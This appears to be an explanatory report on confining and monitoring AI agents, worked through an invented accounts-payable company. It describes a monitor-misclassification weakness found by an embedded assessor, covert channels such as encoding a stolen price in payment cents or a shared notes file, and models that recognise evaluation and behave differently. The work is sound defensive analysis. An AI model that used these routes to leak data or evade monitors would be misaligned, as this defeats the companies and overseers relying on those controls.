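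The first embedded assessment of a frontier developer took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents. The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. One could cause the system to misclassify an internal agent's activity and become much less likely to monitor it. METR thought this weakness would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A test that placed violations only in correctly classified activity would have measured the monitor's recall but missed this weakness.

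One person can cover only a small part of such a system in three weeks, and METR's later investigation at OpenAI was even shorter. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded assessors, and Anthropic's chief executive has committed to a continuing arrangement.

A company can still undermine the independence of an assessor working inside it by refusing access, delaying answers or trying to soften the report. Charnock and colleagues want the assessor to keep editorial control, publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and state whether any redaction affects the conclusions. The company could remove sensitive information but not unwelcome findings, and would have to explain any refusal to provide information. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body.

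They also mention that a contract could let the host withdraw before the findings come out, to ease companies' fears about their reputations. This might persuade more companies to take part, but it would make the published reports less informative. If five companies host an assessment and the two with the worst results withdraw, readers will see only the three better reports.

A permanent outside assessor would be excessive for the invented company. The company's own staff could run the boundary tests. It could also hire an outside firm once a year and after major changes, and let that firm choose the planted violations and report directly to the board. The company can't inspect its model provider on site, but it can ask for the provider's latest independent report and check which systems its assessor examined, for how long, and what the provider declined to show.

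## What confinement and monitoring can guarantee, and what they cannot

Tests give a company failure rates for the attacks it tried. A guarantee also covers attacks nobody has thought of, but it depends on assumptions. In its strongest form, it reads:

*If the listed assumptions hold, this class of effect cannot occur, whatever the agent does.*

*APPA* (2026), a design for controlling where an agent's data may go, claims that its checks hold regardless of the model's behaviour, provided that its trusted computing base (all the hardware and software that a security claim relies on) works. Under that condition, the guarantee would hold even if the agent were mistaken, hijacked or working for an attacker from the start.

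### One guarantee and its assumptions

For the invented company's dollar account, the guarantee could be that the agent cannot cause more than $100,000 to leave the account in any 24 hours. This covers neither who receives the money nor whether the company owed it. It depends on five assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could be false | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel: code that the agent runs cannot take control of the gateway | The kernel or hypervisor has an unpublished flaw | Patching records and escape tests by outsiders |
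| Proxy: the agent can contact the gateway only to submit requests | An internal service that the agent uses can also reach the gateway's settings | Harmless connection attempts from every machine the agent can use |
| Gateway policy: the limit applies to every payment | Payments that a clerk approves skip the running total | A line-by-line review, and test payments of each kind |
| Credential scope: nothing the agent holds can make the bank pay directly | An old bank credential still works | The bank's own list of active credentials |
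| Inventory: the company knows every other program that can pay from the account, and the agent cannot influence any of them | A finance manager's assistant uses her online banking login | A search for unregistered agents, and a bank statement that matches the gateway log |

Sometimes the company can remove an assumption instead of collecting evidence for it. If the gateway runs on the same server as the Python shell, the guarantee depends on the assumption that an attacker can't escape the microVM between them. If the company moves the gateway to a separate machine, an attacker who escapes the microVM still has to break into the gateway.

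The weakest assumption deserves the most work. Suppose the company puts the chance that the inventory is incomplete at 10%, and the chance that each of the other assumptions is false at 1%. However the failures are related,

P(at least one is false) ≤ 10% + 4 × 1% = 14%.

A perfect kernel would lower this limit only to 13%, while a better search for agents could lower it much further. The percentages are guesses, and a false assumption does not mean anyone will exploit it, but the company can no longer say the loss is impossible.

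### A policy with a mathematical proof

Software can check part of the reasoning behind a guarantee. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that run shell commands. The monitor runs each command on a temporary layer over the computer's files, records its system calls and holds its outgoing network requests. From these it infers what the command did, such as copying or uploading a file. If the policy permits everything the command did, the monitor makes the file changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

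Tether also labels files by sensitivity, and the labels follow the data. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, overwrites it with a confidential inventory, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. This causes some false alarms, but Tether doesn't have to work out what the program did with the data.

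Whoever writes the policy can state a rule, such as no network access after reading a sensitive file, and use the proof-checking system Lean to verify that the policy enforces the rule for any sequence of commands. The proof does not cover the step that infers actions from system calls. Sistla and colleagues test that step by generating many file operations whose correct interpretation they already know. They assume that the kernel, tracing software, proxy and Lean work correctly, and they exclude attacks on the kernel.

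The researchers evaluated Tether on 344 harmful and 1,590 harmless runs from two coding benchmarks. It blocked every harmful run they counted as in scope, with false-positive rates of 2.3% and 5.0%. The runs they left out matter for a company. Some acted through systems that Tether does not trace, such as databases, where it can block access but cannot follow individual pieces of data. Others did harm without breaking any system-level rule, and the researchers argue that no formal control could stop these runs without also blocking useful work.

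### Leaks through permitted channels

Secrecy is harder to guarantee than a payment limit. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could let someone else's program process confidential data without the program's owner learning the data. A program that can open only the files it needs may still have ways to send the data out.

A confined program might leak data by leaving it in storage that the program's owner can read later. It might also encode the data in a legitimate output, such as the amount it bills for its services. Lampson called a third kind of route a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for communication. For example, a program can vary how heavily it uses the processor, and another program on the same machine can read the message from the changes in speed. Interference slows such a channel, but a suitable code can still get the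 message through.

The accounts-payable agent's payments can carry hidden information, as the bill does in Lampson's example. Suppose a dishonest supplier hijacks the agent to learn a competitor's price, which is $4,815.20. The agent pays the supplier's open order in three instalments ending in 48, 15 and 20 cents, which together give the price. The gateway allows all three because they are within the limits and the order's balance.

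Lampson's simplest rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program from calling any other program. He considered this impractical, and an agent that pays suppliers could not follow it. His weaker rule requires any program that a confined program calls to be either trusted or confined itself. OpenAI's July tests show why this matters, because the agents had no direct internet access but the package store did.

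He also proposed masking, in which the customer decides what the program sends through each channel. The invented company could have the gateway take the amount from the order and make all payments on a fixed date. The agent would then decide only whether to pay, which conveys one bit of information.

Email needs more variety, so the company might limit the agent to eight fixed messages. Choosing one of eight conveys log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A six-digit price takes about 20 bits, so a supplier who sent 100 invoices a day and received a reply to each could still collect 15 prices a day. With free text, a single email could contain the whole price list. Lampson suggested limiting a covert channel's capacity when closing it would require too many resources.

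He thought there was "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in even a moderately complex system. A guarantee that no confidential data can leave would therefore depend on an assumption the company cannot verify. A narrower claim, such as that the choice of message can leak at most three bits per email, is easier to defend. Leaks are also harder to discover than errors. Lampson observed that incorrect output is evidence that a program did its job badly, but usually nothing shows that it leaked data.

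### Rules that a monitor cannot enforce from one run

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which rules a mechanism can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and stops the program before a violation. The mechanism cannot see future steps or what the program would have done in other circumstances. Any rule it enforces must therefore meet three conditions:

- The rule judges each run separately.
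- Every violation shows at a definite point in the run.
- Nothing the program does afterwards can undo the violation.

Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. To enforce this rule, the monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. The $100,000 limit is also a safety property, because the violation occurs at the payment that takes the total above the limit.

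A monitor that can only stop the agent can prevent excessive payments but cannot ensure that suppliers get paid. "The agent eventually pays every valid invoice" is not a safety property, because an unpaid invoice could still be paid later. A 30-day deadline would make it one, but the monitor still could not enforce it, because the deadline can pass while the agent is stopped.

Even a simple rule against sending depends on a complete definition of "send". Schneider warned that some ways of sending a message may be hidden deep in a system and that the definition has to include all of them. A monitor that watched only the agent's mailbox would miss data sent through a hostname lookup.

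Rules about information flow fail the first condition, because whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this to an assistant that may tell others when its user is free but not why she is busy. In one run, a busy hour is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same hour is a confidential interview and it offers slot 11. Both slots are free in both runs, so neither offer looks wrong on its own, and only comparing the runs shows that the reason for the busy hour may have affected the choice.

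A simplified version of their rule, for any two runs t and t′, is

if I(t) = I(t′) and P(t) = P(t′), then O(t) = O(t′).

Here I is the task and other ordinary inputs, P is the private information the assistant may use, and O is what the assistant discloses. A monitor that looks at only one run can compare that run only with itself, so the rule always holds. Such a monitor, if it never raises a false alarm, cannot flag any violation, however capable the model behind it.

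Nine language models each checked the assistant's actions one at a time in 30 trials. Eight never blocked anything. The ninth blocked an action in three trials, but it also blocked one in a harmless control. When the models saw both runs together, eight found the problem every time and the other found it 17 times. The result shows that comparing runs helps models detect the leak, but the scenarios were synthetic, so it doesn't show how often real assistants leak this way. If an assistant chose slots partly at random, detecting the leak would take many comparisons, and the evidence would still be statistical.

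A company can compare runs or accept false alarms. Schneider noted that a monitor can enforce a stricter safety property that rules out leaks along with some harmless behaviour. For example, it could block all email once a run has read another supplier's prices. Pandey and colleagues also suggest generating each disclosure only from information the agent may use for it. This suits the accounts-payable agent best. A run with access only to Brandt's records cannot base an email to Brandt on a competitor's price, unless the price enters the run another way.

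A monitor can still catch many harmful sequences if it tracks the right totals. Pandey and colleagues also tested an agent running the model Qwen3-30B. In 22 of 60 runs, the agent disclosed more of a calendar in total than the user had agreed to. With a guard that compared each action with the task, the agent did so in 20 of 60 runs. With a guard that tracked the total disclosed, the agent never did so, and the guard blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs.

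*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) found that the class of rules Schneider had described earlier includes some that no monitor can enforce. It also studied mechanisms that rewrite a program before it runs so that it cannot break a rule. Other researchers showed that monitors can enforce some rules beyond safety properties if they can insert or suppress actions as well as halt the program. A company could apply program rewriting to the Python scripts an agent produces, but it has no comparable way to rewrite the language model itself.

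Hamlen and colleagues also separate two reasons a monitor can fail. It may not observe the events that matter, or it may lack the computing power to draw the right conclusion from them. A more capable monitor can help only with the second problem, so without delivery records it still could not find the missing pumps.

### Payments that satisfy every rule

Brandt sends two invoices for $4,200, each for pumps on a valid order, but only one set of pumps arrives. Both payments would go to the approved account and fit within the order's balance, so a rule that checks only the order, account and amount must allow both or block both. Paying for the missing pumps would be authorised harm, meaning harm from an action that satisfies every access rule.

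The company can extend the rule so that the gateway holds a payment until the warehouse records a delivery. This would stop payment for the missing pumps but not for broken ones. An inspection record would help with those, but each new record takes work, and someone could falsify it. Some facts may not be in any record, such as a manager's decision last week that the company no longer needs the pumps.

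OpenAI's subscription example is another case of authorised harm. OpenAI says that no single layer can determine that an action is safe. Instructions can improve the model's judgement, isolation can contain its code, payment rules can enforce business limits, and approval can settle unclear cases. Even together, these layers can miss a mistake if they all rely on the same false invoice.

Lampson noted, before AI agents existed, that a program may fail to do its job properly even when the customer has prevented all unauthorised access. He saw no general technical solution except certifying the program, which nobody can do for a language model's judgement about invoices. Tallam accepts a similar limit, describing the five-plane architecture as governing an agent's actions rather than the model's behaviour. The architecture's correctness properties rest on structural arguments, without formal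 proofs.

Enforced limits can still cap the damage. The agent might pay for missing pumps, but it cannot pay more than $100,000 in a day or more than the company's open orders. The loss from a contract signed by mistake has no such cap unless the company limits which contracts the agent can sign.

An agent could also do harm gradually, through many permitted actions. Mallah (2026) describes such an agent in *NIST RFI Response*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI. The agent slowly collects data, credentials and influence while staying below the thresholds that would trigger an alert. Mallah suggests treating the accumulation itself as a warning sign. This is fairly easy for the accounts-payable agent, because a fresh run for each invoice should have no reason to keep credentials or supplier data afterwards.

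### Why layers fail together

Several layers give much less protection if one fault can disable them all. Suppose three controls each miss 1% of harmful actions. If their failures are independent, all three will miss one action in a million. Now suppose that in one case in 1,000, something disables all three:

P(all three fail) = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.001.

The shared fault makes a complete failure about 1,000 times more likely. A fourth control with the same weakness would hardly change the result. At the invented company, the layers might share any of these:

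| What the layers share | How they could fail together | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| A model | The agent, its reviewer and the monitor misread the same sentence | Use fixed rules for hard limits and another provider's model for review |
| An administrator | One stolen account changes the payment policy, opens the firewall and stops the logging | Use separate accounts and require a second person for policy changes |
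| An identity service | The ledger and gateway both accept a forged token | Apply payment limits to the whole account, whoever makes the request |
| Supplier records | The gateway uses altered bank details and the clerk phones an altered number | Keep the approved details and phone numbers where the agent cannot edit them |

Mallah argues that an AI supervisor may fall for the same evasions as the AI it checks. He would therefore put fixed rules outside the model first, because a rule that does not reason cannot be deceived. Such a rule cannot be persuaded, but it can still produce the wrong result if its data is false. For example, if someone alters the approved bank account in the gateway's records, the gateway will apply its rule correctly and pay the wrong person.

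Agents that share a model can also fail together. Mallah warns that the total risk across a large deployment could be orders of magnitude greater than the risk from one agent, though he gives no calculation. Suppose a large company has 200 agents on one model, each with a 1% chance of failing on any given day. It would average two failures a day, whether or not the failures are related. If they are independent, more than six in a day would be rare. If a single cause makes all the agents fail together, the company might see no failures for months and then 200 at once.

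A response team that can handle two failures a day would be overwhelmed. If 200 agents can each pay out $100,000 a day, together they can pay out $20 million, so the company needs a limit on the total as well as on each agent.

### Harm that arises between agents

Suppose one agent can read supplier prices but cannot email outsiders, and another has the reverse permissions. Both can use a shared notes file. The first agent saves a competitor's price there, and the second copies it into an email to Brandt. The first agent's monitor records it writing a note, and the second agent's monitor records it answering a supplier. In Lampson's terms, the shared file is a storage channel.

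Mallah argues that the design of monitors for individual agents prevents them from detecting this kind of coordination. He cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where he says interactions between agents produced behaviour none of their designers intended. The message boards in OpenAI's July tests are stronger evidence that agents can coordinate without permission, because METR examined the agents' messages and transcripts.

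To find the leaked price, the monitor would have to follow the note from one agent to the other. A label on the note could also stop the email, if both agents' tools enforce it. For other harms, the company may need totals across all its agents, such as their combined payments to one supplier. Mallah says that research on detecting emergent coordination between agents is still at an early stage, with no validated method.

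### Moving to a more capable model

A complete review of the $100,000 limit remains valid when the company changes the agent's model, as long as the gateway and its policy stay the same. The evidence for the assumptions behind the limit may go out of date sooner. A failed escape attempt shows only that one agent could not escape in one test. SandboxEscapeBench's first results were out of date within about two months, even though the container weaknesses in the benchmark had not changed.

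| Evidence from the old model | Value for a more capable one |
|---|---|
| Complete review of the payment limit | Still valid if the gateway and policy are unchanged |
| Blocked connection attempts | Still valid for the routes tested, but the new model may find others |
| Failed attempts to escape the sandbox | Weak, because the new model may succeed |
| The monitor's recall | Needs a new test, because the model may misbehave in different ways |
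| A low rate of harmful actions | Needs a new test |

Evidence about a model's good behaviour is the least likely to carry over. Pandey and colleagues ran 80 scheduling trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found no leaks of the hidden reason, so the true leak rate is probably below 3.7%. But this safety came from the model, and they warn that it "may not survive the next model". In their calendar test without a guard, Qwen3-30B disclosed too much in 22 of 60 runs and Gemma-4 in none. Because these are not successive versions of one model, the comparison shows how widely behaviour can vary between models but not whether newer ones are safer.

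A more capable agent may also need a better monitor. Mallah cites an MIT group's finding that oversight breaks down predictably as the supervised model becomes more capable than its supervisor. A comparably capable model from another provider seems a better choice for the monitor than a second copy of the agent's own model.

Test results can also be harder to interpret. Mallah points to evidence that some models recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. If the new model is better at this than the old one, the same clean result will be weaker evidence. This is another reason to put hard limits on the worst effects, since those limits do not depend on the model behaving as it did in the test.

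### What limits and monitors can still do

The $100,000 limit caps the loss before anyone has worked out why the agent misbehaved.

Even a mediocre monitor can greatly shorten a series of harmful runs. If it catches half of all harmful runs and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses ten in a row is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. At the daily limit, discovering a theft after two days instead of 11 would save up to $900,000. But repetition will not help if the monitor cannot detect that kind of theft at all, or if the agent sends the whole price list in its first email.

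Monitoring can also deter people. A supplier who knows that the company compares invoices with deliveries has less reason to bill for pumps it did not deliver, and an employee whose name appears beside each approval has more reason to read the request. It is much less clear that monitoring deters a model, which might behave well only when it detects monitoring.

When prevention fails, good records help the company recover money and notify the people affected. Tallam traces this idea to the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, who held that a system that cannot prevent a compromise should at least record it reliably.

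Mallah wants monitors of higher-risk agents to be able to shut the agents down, because an agent can act faster than a person can respond to an alert. He also warns that an organisation can keep the formal power to switch off its agents but lose the staff and skills to work without them. With only two clerks left, the invented company could probably manage without the agent for an afternoon, but not for a week.
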